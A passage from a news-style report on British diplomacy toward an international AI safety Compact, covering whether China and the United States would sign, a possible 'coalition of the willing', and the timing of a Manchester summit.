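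China would also have to agree, so British officials are seeking a promise on the safe use of AI from the country that Britain's cyber agency considers most likely to be able to attack Britain with it. An unnamed senior figure told Politico that Britain might need something like a "coalition of the willing", in which the countries that agree go ahead without the rest. That would be easier to arrange and might produce a more demanding text, but without the United States it would leave out the government with the most direct legal power over Anthropic and OpenAI.

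Few people knew what form the Compact would take. Politico expected private talks to begin, but no substantive step, when Trump handed over the presidency in Miami later in December. Britain still had no timetable for an AI bill. Burnham admitted to MPs that the world could not wait for the Manchester summit, which will take place at the end of the year in which his advisers think progress could start to accelerate.
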